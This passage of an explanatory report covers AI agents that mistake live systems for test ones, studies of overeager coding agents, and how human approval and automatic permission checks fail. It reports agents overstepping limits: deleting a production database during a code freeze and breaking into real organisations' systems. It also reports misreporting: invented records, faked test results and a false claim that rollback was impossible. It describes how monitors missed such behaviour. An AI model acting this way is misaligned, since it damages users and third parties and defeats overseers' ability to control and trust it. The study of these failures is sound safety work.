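An earlier case shows that instructions alone may not stop an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using a Replit coding agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was to change anything. The agent still deleted his production database, including records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

According to gu-log's *Amazon's AI Decided to 'Delete and Recreate' Production* (2026), the agent then made up 4,000 records, faked test results and wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back the deletion. These details are second-hand, since the blog post retells someone else's list of incidents.

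The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Removing that access during the freeze would have prevented the deletion even if the agent ignored the instruction. The invented records are the part of this case closest to a mock. They can delay the repair by making the database look intact, whereas missing records would produce an error.

### Anthropic's security tests

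The best-documented incidents come from Anthropic's security tests, because the company could compare the models' actions with their written reasoning. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test machines connected, and the models broke into the systems of real organizations.

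Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three incidents involving three different models. The models had all been told they were in a simulation, but they responded differently to signs that they weren't.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In all four of its runs it eventually recognized that the company's system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
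- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. Early on it wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.
- **An internal research model** spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. When it later realized that its target was real, it stopped.

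In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

For the September analysis, researchers also took each result Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding context, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way. So it could recognize the evidence, but mostly didn't during the task.

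The researchers then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and varied what it saw.

| What the researchers added | What the model did |
| --- | --- |
| Signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |

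In the first row, the model's stated doubts had little effect on what it did. Anthropic warns that the reruns are imperfect copies of the incident, and that a model may continue bad behavior already in its transcript. Still, asking an agent whether it has considered that a host might be live would be a weak safeguard if the agent can say yes and carry on.

Reminders worked better when they came right before the action. At other points in the incident, the researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read. When it had taken three more turns, it stopped in only 40%. This suggests that if an agent working on a shop's site is warned at the start of a long task, the warning may no longer work by the time the agent reaches the "Save" button. A check just before each write,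 like the one agent-browser uses in its saved flows, is better timed.

In one follow-up, a researcher asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, or less, without giving new evidence. In the earlier shop example, asking was worthwhile at any chance above about 0.4%, so even a 1% chance would have been a good reason to stop.

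#### How Anthropic's judgment changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend). The models had been told something false, and Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" believed it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) still cited the operational failure, but added that the models themselves had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By 9 September, after the reruns, the company called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It also wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

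The revised judgment is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as the models' own words, but it doesn't absolve the people who set up the tests. Anthropic accepts that the false statement about internet access may have made it harder for the models to tell what was real. It now advises test designers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the agent may explain away whatever contradicts it.

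The same advice applies to an online shop. Telling the agent "Don't save anything to `shop.example`" is useful even if the user is mistaken about how staging works, whereas "This is the staging site" is wrong if the page writes to the live database.

Some of Anthropic's monitors read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage or reckless behavior. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A person who approves an agent's write should therefore see the actual request and its destination, not just the agent's description.

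### Honest mistakes and decisions to go on

Most of these cases fall somewhere between agents that were misinformed and agents that knew better.

| Case | What the agent seems to have got wrong | What is known about its doubts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visa applications | Whether it could use the live site in place of the practice form | Unclear |
| Police tip | What submitting the form would do | No sign that it meant to mislead |
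| PocketOS | What its request would delete | It later said it hadn't checked |
| Replit | Whether it could act during a freeze | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whether it had permission to attack the company | It knew the company was real and went on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Whether the internet was real | It raised doubts, dismissed them and went on |
| Research model | Whether the internet was real | It tested, misread the results, and stopped when it realized |

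The research model comes closest to an honest mistake, though Anthropic thinks its reading of the evidence was biased toward continuing. The model kept attacking the target in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model continuing despite doubt. Unlike those two, the PocketOS agent, by its own account, didn't look for evidence at all.

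Better ways to classify hosts as test or live might have helped in the PocketOS case. They wouldn't have helped with Opus 4.7, which had already worked out that the company was real, or with Replit's agent, which had an instruction to leave everything alone. Those agents needed to ask what they were allowed to do. When Anthropic edited Opus 4.7's transcript to include clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An agent therefore has to establish both whether a system is live and whether it has permission to act before it changes anything.

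Several of the incidents also started with an obstacle in the test environment. The practice visa form was unavailable, PocketOS's staging task hit a credential mismatch, and both Opus 4.7 and the research model had trouble reaching their fictional targets. In each case the agent then acted on something real. In its August guidance, Anthropic recommends confirming that a test can be completed before running it, because agents look for other ways to finish when it can't.

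When someone gives an agent a mock or a test copy to work with, the instructions should say what to do if it breaks, such as "If staging is down, stop and tell me. Don't use the live site."

### Why incident reports can't give a rate

Reported incidents don't show how often agents confuse test and live systems. PocketOS lost its database in one agent session, but nobody has counted the sessions in which agents worked on staging without affecting production.

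Anthropic's figures don't give a rate that applies to an agent that edits a shop's website. Its July review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but the review looked only at security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it missed the January incident. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the first four. Many of those transcripts come from work with no connection to the internet, so dividing by 481 million would make the risk look far too small.

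A dramatic incident, such as a nine-second deletion followed by a written confession, is also more likely to be reported than a wrong delivery setting on a small shop's website. Some incidents go unnoticed even by the people they affect. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. When it contacted the organizations that its models had broken into, neither of the two it reached had detected anything.

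Most accounts come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane had to answer to customers and could blame two vendors. PointGuard AI sells security products for AI, and Anthropic sells the model that was running in several of these cases. The White House task force on AI called the use of government systems "fraudulent", while Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

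Amazon's cloud business had an outage of about 13 hours in December 2025. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) relays a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system used by customers. Amazon blamed human error, according to gu-log. Both accounts could be true, since a person may have given the agent more access than it needed.

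First accounts can also be wrong or incomplete. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery. A count of permanent losses based on summaries like this one would wrongly include PocketOS.

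## Experiments on overstepping and on approval

In experiments, coding agents often do more than a harmless request allows, and people approving their actions miss many of the dangerous ones. Automatic checks do better than people against plainly dangerous commands, but they miss most oversteps when the request doesn't set limits. No known experiment included faked or intercepted network requests, so the results apply to them only by analogy.

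### How often agents exceed a harmless request

An overeager action is a step an agent takes to complete a task without the user's authorization. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such steps are by giving coding agents harmless tasks in folders that contain traps. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy up five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the production credentials. Deleting the two junk files completes the task, but three of the four products tested also deleted the credentials.

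The researchers started from 101 expert-written scenarios covering 24 kinds of overstepping. A program then varied the wording, the files, the traps and how clearly the request stated what was allowed. It kept a variant only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer traps than a scripted overeager one. All but 5 of the 505 variants passed, and those 5 were duplicates, so the filter had little effect.

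Fixed rules flagged runs as overeager based on the agent's commands, its tool calls and copies of the files before and after. Two people then labeled 50 of the runs, 25 of which the rules had flagged. Their labels supported 19 of the flags, and they found no overeager runs among the other 25, so the published rates are more likely too high than too low.

The study covered about 7,500 runs on four products (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands) with six models. One part used 76 pairs of scenarios that were identical except that one version in each pair included a statement of what the user had consented to.

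| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager runs with the scope stated | Overeager runs with the statement removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0 of 76 (0.0%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 16 of 76 (21.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |

The paper's headline figure, a rise from 0.0% to 17.1% in Claude Code, comes from GLM-4.6, which isn't an Anthropic model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar rise.

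The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of runs where the request gave no limits. The rate was only 2.6 percentage points lower where the request explicitly ruled things out, a gap small enough that it could be chance. The 76 pairs were a hand-picked pilot, and when the researchers repeated one condition with a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. Stating the scope probably helps, but how much is unclear from these results.

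The choice of product made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues.

That ranking did not hold in *SNARE*, where Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke overstepping instead of sampling it evenly. They ran four products with five models, 500 times for each combination. After each batch, their software gave more of the remaining runs to the kinds of scenario that had triggered the most overstepping. It also added pressure to the requests, such as "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes", or planted bait files.

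The agents overstepped in 1,951 of the 10,000 runs, or 19.5%. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The paper calls these elicitation rates because they measure how often the method can provoke overstepping, so they don't imply that a fifth of ordinary tasks go wrong. The rules counted any file that an agent added or removed as overstepping, even if the user would have accepted the change. One of the added phrases was "Feel free to clean up anything else", and an agent that acted on it could have been counted as overeager.

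OpenHands went from the most restrained product in the earlier paper to the least restrained in the later one. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 42.8%, up from 1.1%. Qu and colleagues think the broader rules and targeted sampling plausibly explain increases like this one. An operator therefore can't pick a safe product from either set of results. Both papers suggest that the software around the model matters a lot. In *SNARE*, the software accounted for 56% of the variation between combinations of the two, and the model for 21%.

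Neither paper tests network interception. The first paper's list of 55 kinds of action includes eight that use the network, such as uploads and port scans, but none that changes or fakes another program's requests. *SNARE* excludes network side effects and browser state. An agent could set a route that aborts every order on a live shop and still pass both tests, because the route needn't leave a file behind.

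Agents seem to overstep most when they have to work out the target. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. When the request named the target, at most 3% of requests led to an out-of-scope action. When the request gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", the share was 31% for both Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex.

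The researchers then added a short statement of the limits, such as which environment the agent could change and whose files it could delete. In 384 reruns, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The statement contained the same rules the researchers used to judge the result, so this result is close to a best case. A shop owner could write a similar statement, such as "Change only the test copy at `test.shop.example`, and don't save anything anywhere else."

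### How often people catch a dangerous command

Claude Code traditionally asked the user to approve commands one by one. Its newer "auto mode" has a separate model review them instead and block the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default in August and described an experiment that compared the two approaches.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of them (89%).

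Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people had approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the check or the human reviewers could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. Those six were about 5% of what the check missed. A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first misses, which the human reviewers in this study rarely did.

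Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after approving many of them. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

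The setting may have made people careless. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. An owner who saw their own live database named in a prompt might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and these commands were meant to be obvious. The rate for owners on their own systems is probably higher than 13.6%, but the study can't show by how much.

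Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a launch. Its article doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't tell whether they favored the check. It also doesn't mention any interception command. A call that tells the browser to answer `**/api/orders` with a 201 looks much less alarming than a command that deletes a disk, and both people and the check might miss it more often.

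#### Approvals in ordinary use

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone shows little, because most prompts are probably about safe commands, which people are right to approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. But the gap between the two rates doesn't measure attention to danger, because a plan gives people more to object to, including a design they dislike.

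About 62% of users have at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found something similar in 290 public reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

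Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm occurred and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the check.

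Flagged sessions aren't a random sample. The safety software picks out sessions that look risky, so harm is probably far rarer in ordinary use. The comparison between the two groups could also be misleading. Suppose both ways of working are equally harmful, but the software also flags sessions in which the check blocked something:

| Invented example | Manual approval | Automatic check |
| --- | --- | --- |
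| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 10 | 10 |
| All flagged sessions | 159 | 417 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The percentages match Anthropic's, although the check prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't describe the flagging in enough detail to rule this out. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved more production work, where more damage was possible. The field data fit the experiment but would be weak evidence on their own.

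### What the automatic check misses

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an earlier test of the check. A fast first stage allows or flags each action, and a second stage uses written rules to reason about the flagged ones. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They don't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead to a bad decision, or its tools' output, which might contain hostile instructions.

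The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. At that rate, a task with 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one needless block, if blocks are independent. This is tolerable because the agent receives the reason for each block and can try a safer approach. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The check missed nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the check might miss those more often.

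In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the check treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. The check accepted apparent approval without determining whether it covered everything the new action could affect. Anthropic tried changing the check's instructions, but every change made the check worse overall.

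Agents that use mocks could easily create the same confusion. Suppose a shop owner approves a fake payment error on the test copy of the shop in the morning. In the afternoon, the agent asks to set the same route while it has the live checkout open. The command and pattern are the same, but the earlier approval doesn't cover the live shop.

Another problem is that the check has limited information. It reviews calls to external tools, so it would probably receive the call that set up a mock. But when the agent later presses "Save", the call may show only a click, not the request that the page sends. If a development server forwards that request to the live shop, the check may be unable to detect this, because the forwarding rule is in a file that the agent read but the check didn't receive.

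#### Rules that nobody wrote down

The products' automatic checks did far worse in the tests by Yang and colleagues than in Anthropic's. Claude Code's check approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Claude Code's check was also inconsistent: when it judged the same 24 actions three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16.

Much of the difference arises because Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, while Yang and colleagues used actions that look like routine work, such as deleting old test files that happen to belong to a colleague. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor any tool output mentioned, so the checks couldn't apply it.

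Next, the researchers added the statement of limits to the original requests and put the same actions to each product's check again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A stronger model wasn't a good substitute for clear limits. Switching to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cut the misses from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. More context helped once the limits were explicit. In a nine-model version of the test, the miss rate was 9% with the limits alone, 2% when the models could also read tool outputs, and 1% when they could also see who owned each target.

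Misplaced mocks seem closer to these routine-looking actions than to Anthropic's planted commands. Setting a route is normal work, but whether it is acceptable depends on facts the command may not show, such as which shop the page is connected to. The user often knows those facts, which is a better reason to ask them than hoping they will spot a dangerous command.

### Fewer questions or better ones

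*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and compared them with commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission prompts, and users can't always control those checks.

Asking for approval less often may help if reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything for a fixed number of reviews, then gets two percentage points worse with each further one. With that number set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system asked about every action, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions.

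This result depends on assuming that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence that they do. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, which supports the assumption. But Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers caught only about 17% early on. If that rate is typical of quick yes-or-no prompts, asking less often would at best bring people back to 17%.

People can do much better than that. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

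Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher rate. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were for something the user hadn't requested. A developer may see hundreds of routine commands before a dangerous one, which makes it harder to stay alert.

A second group in Yan's study had fewer prompts, because a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven oversteps, for participants to review. This group blocked 53.9% of the oversteps, so cutting the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. However, the study took only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

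A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions. Those rules sent 199 oversteps back to them, and they approved 133. This group blocked only about 40% of oversteps overall, yet felt as much in control as the others.

The wording of an approval prompt may matter more than the number of prompts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In their main example, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into `report.csv` and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine if the prompt shows only this last step,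 because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
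| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The benefit of the last step, from the log to the stated effect, is less certain. The adjusted estimate was a drop of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. Only 20 people used each kind of prompt, and real users rarely face a stream where half the actions are unsafe. People also refused slightly more safe actions as the prompts got longer.

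The invoice example closely resembles the earlier case of the invented shop settings. If an approval prompt showed only `PUT /api/settings`, the person reading it couldn't tell that the settings came from a mock.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined when an agent should stop so that people can check its work. In the experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. In one version they checked the work only at the end, and in the other the agent also stopped at points that a model had chosen to save time. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the extra stops, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. In an earlier part of the study, one participant objected to checking every step, saying "I'd rather do it myself."

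Zhou and colleagues measured time, not harm. Their model assumes that people can correct a mistake and redo the work, but that assumption doesn't hold for a live order. If an agent has already charged a customer, a check at the next convenient stopping point is too late to prevent the charge.

### How many questions, and what to put in them

The earlier threshold for asking, about a 0.4% chance that a host was live, holds only if asking always prevents the loss. If people catch only a fraction of the dangerous cases, the threshold becomes 0.4% divided by that fraction. It rises to about 3% at the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's study, and to about 8% at the 5% rate from late in a session.

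A prompt that people barely read gives little protection, so the agent needs to ask a better question or the operator needs to block the action. That doesn't mean an agent should go ahead with a write when the chance of harm is 2%. If a task is only to fix the layout of a page, nobody needs to place an order on the live shop, and a rule that forbids orders is safer than one that requires the agent to ask about them.

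An agent can read a page or look at the request log without asking. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, the students didn't want to be interrupted while it searched for files, but they were unhappy when it sent an email without showing it to them first. The paper recommends a preview and a confirmation before anything irreversible or visible to others. A live order is both irreversible and visible to others, so the recommendation applies to it.

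For a longer task, it makes sense to agree on a plan first, since people seem to engage with plans. The plan should name the hosts the agent may change and what it must leave alone. An automatic check can also use these limits, which it would otherwise lack. Approving the plan shouldn't count as approving a write it doesn't mention.

The agent should then ask about a write just before it happens and describe the effect. A prompt such as "Allow click? [y/N]" gives the user almost nothing to judge. For the settings page, a useful one might look like this:

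```
Action:        press "Save" on the settings page
Request:       PUT https://shop.example/api/settings
Effect:        replaces the live shop's delivery countries with "Testland"
Source:        a mock that is still active in this session
Undo:          only from a backup
Your request:  "Show me how the page looks with one country"
```

An agent that could fill in the "Effect" and "Source" lines correctly would see that it shouldn't save at all. The browser software should supply these facts where it can, since it has a record of which routes are active and can read what the page is about to send. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate monitor instead of the agent's own account. In a separate test, that monitor detected 107 of 120 violations.

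The "Undo" line follows *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, which suggests that prompts show whether an action can be reversed. The study also warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or a need to keep moving rather than trust, so software shouldn't treat ten quick approvals as permission for an eleventh action.

One of the practitioners refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another approach. Similarly, if a user refuses a route, an agent could still mock the response by running a script in the page. A refusal should therefore apply to the result, here a fake response on the live checkout, whichever tool the agent would use to produce it.

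Sometimes an open question is better than a yes-or-no prompt. A user can't answer "What does `localhost:3000` save to?" by pressing "y" and has to tell the agent something it doesn't know. This advantage is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of question.

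## Whose permission is needed, case by case

A clear question doesn't help if the agent asks someone who can't give permission. Suppose a customer of shop.example asks an agent to find out why the shop's checkout is slow. The customer can let the agent block scripts in their own browser, but can't authorize it to change a rule at the shop's gateway, even if the agent has found a password that works there.

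### Three permissions

An interception may need permission from the user, from the owner of the system, and from the people whose traffic it changes.

A user can approve changes to their own browser, account and data. If an agent fakes a stock level in its own session, only the user and the agent see the false number, so the user's approval is enough.

The owner of a service decides what may be done to it and its records, and gives some permission in advance. For example, the owner of a public shop lets anyone open its pages and place genuine orders, but this permission doesn't cover test orders or made-up login headers. When a shop's owner gives an agent a task on that shop, one approval can cover both the browser and the shop, but an employee's approval may not cover both. A marketing assistant's login might allow changes to the delivery countries even though nobody has put the assistant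 in charge of them. An agent using that login has no more authority than the assistant.

The people whose traffic is altered are harder to ask. A shop can't get each visitor's consent before it deliberately makes recommendations fail for ten minutes, so the owner has to decide for them. That is reasonable if the owner keeps the harm small, as Netflix does by limiting its live experiments. But an owner can't approve everything on customers' behalf. For example, running the gateway doesn't entitle a shop to send customers receipts for orders it has discarded.

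To work out whose permission it needs, an agent has to know where the interception rule runs, whose requests it intercepts and whose records those requests can change. A proxy on a family's computer intercepts everyone's traffic, so the person who asked for it may not be the only person whose permission is needed. A rule in a private browser session intercepts only the agent's own requests, but if one of those requests saves settings on a live online shop, it changes the shop's records and affects its customers.

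### Ad blockers and Comcast

Many people use ad blockers, which intercept a live site's requests for advertisements and abort them in the user's own browser, without asking the site's owner. The publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, and in April 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that offering the blocker wasn't unfair competition. Users decide whether to install it, and publishers can respond, for instance by shutting out visitors who block ads.

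The ruling supports people's right to refuse what a site sends to their own browser, even when this costs the site's owner money. It gives less support to a mock that leads to a write, because blocking an ad doesn't put false data in the publisher's records.

In July 2025 the same court considered Springer's claim that Adblock Plus infringes its copyright by altering the code of its web pages while the browser is processing them. A court in Hamburg had rejected the claim, but the Federal Court sent the case back because the lower court hadn't properly established whether copyright protects the code and whether the blocker modifies it. So German law is less settled on changing a page's code than on blocking its ads, and an agent that replaces a script on someone else's live page is closer to changing code. Both cases were against the company that makes the blocker, so neither decides what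 an individual user may do.

Comcast, a US internet provider, interfered with traffic at a shared point. In 2007, tests by journalists and campaigners showed that it was cutting off some subscribers' BitTorrent file-sharing uploads. Its equipment sent each computer a forged message that appeared to come from the other and ended the connection. Comcast said it was managing congestion. In August 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, ruled 3–2 that this wasn't reasonable network management, partly because Comcast also interfered when the network wasn't congested. The FCC ordered Comcast to stop and to disclose what it had been doing.

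Comcast ran the network, so it had the owner's permission, but the people whose connections it broke hadn't agreed, and the forgery made it hard for them to find out. A fake success message at a shop's gateway has the same problem, because customers can't tell it from a real one. With an accurate error message, they would at least know to try again later.

In 2010, a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order because the agency hadn't shown that it had the authority to issue it. The court didn't decide whether Comcast had treated its subscribers properly, so the case is useful in arguments about shared interception but doesn't set a binding rule.

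The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act sets another limit by making it a crime to knowingly send commands that intentionally damage a computer without authorization. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, which could describe both overwritten settings and a gateway that rejects orders. An agent's honest mistake might not meet the requirement of intent. The Act also prohibits exceeding authorized access, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that someone who may look up information on a computer doesn't break that rule by looking it up for a forbidden purpose. An agent could therefore do something the owner has prohibited without anyone violating the Act, so legality alone is not a high enough standard.

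The federal Wiretap Act restricts capturing the contents of other people's communications in transit. One party's consent is usually enough, though some states, such as California, often require everyone's. A shop is a party to the requests its customers send it, but a café whose network carries those requests isn't. The Act applies most directly to observing traffic, so an interception rule that covers other people's traffic may need permission even if it only reads.

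### What the published rules cover

AI companies' rules for agents are clearer about shared interception than about mocks in a browser. The most specific list is in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, which covers Claude Code's auto mode. By default, its automatic check blocks production deploys and changes to shared infrastructure. Several entries on the list concern interception:

- changing name-server records or the certificates that sites use for encryption
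- creating resources in Kubernetes that run on every machine or "intercept cluster traffic"
- pointing an API address or proxy at an outside host that doesn't fit the task
- reaching a public host through a rewritten proxy or name-server configuration

The list doesn't mention browser routes or mocks. A call to a mock tool would normally still go to the check, but the check has no published rule for such calls.

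The check allows read-only HTTP requests and lets Anthropic's browser agent open `localhost`. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the fuller wording from March, which allowed GET requests only if they didn't modify anything or carry sensitive information in the URL. That is better than judging a request by its method alone. Opening a page at `localhost` is usually harmless, but saving something there may not be.

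Users can lift most of these blocks, but they have to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. One approval normally covers one action. Telling Claude "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. Anthropic instructs the check to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it.

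This arrangement can confuse the user's permission with the owner's. A company can add its own block rules, but Anthropic's configuration reference warns that a developer's personal exception can override ordinary block rules. The developer running the agent could then approve a gateway change that the company meant to prevent. To prevent this, the company has to use a "hard deny" rule, which no approval lifts, or a rule that blocks the action before it reaches the check.

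By default, the check also treats a host as sensitive, and restricts remote logins to it, only if its name contains `prod` or `production`, so it misses the live shop at `shop.example`. The company can list its live hosts instead, but the list replaces the name pattern, so a host left off the list loses this protection even if its name contains `prod`.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. This is sensible if the reviewer reads the change and knows the system. Clicking "approve" on a prompt, as the paid testers did, gives much less protection.

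Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, is more general. The January 2026 version asks Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorized it to do, and not to harm or deceive third parties on their behalf. So a user's approval wouldn't justify giving a customer a fake receipt. The constitution also advises particular caution just before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

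#### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), its rules for its models, required an agent and its user to agree on which goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop and ask. Examples of side effects included changing external documents through POST requests. Agents were to prefer methods that disrupted users and non-users as little as possible, and to stay within the agreed scope even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's interest.

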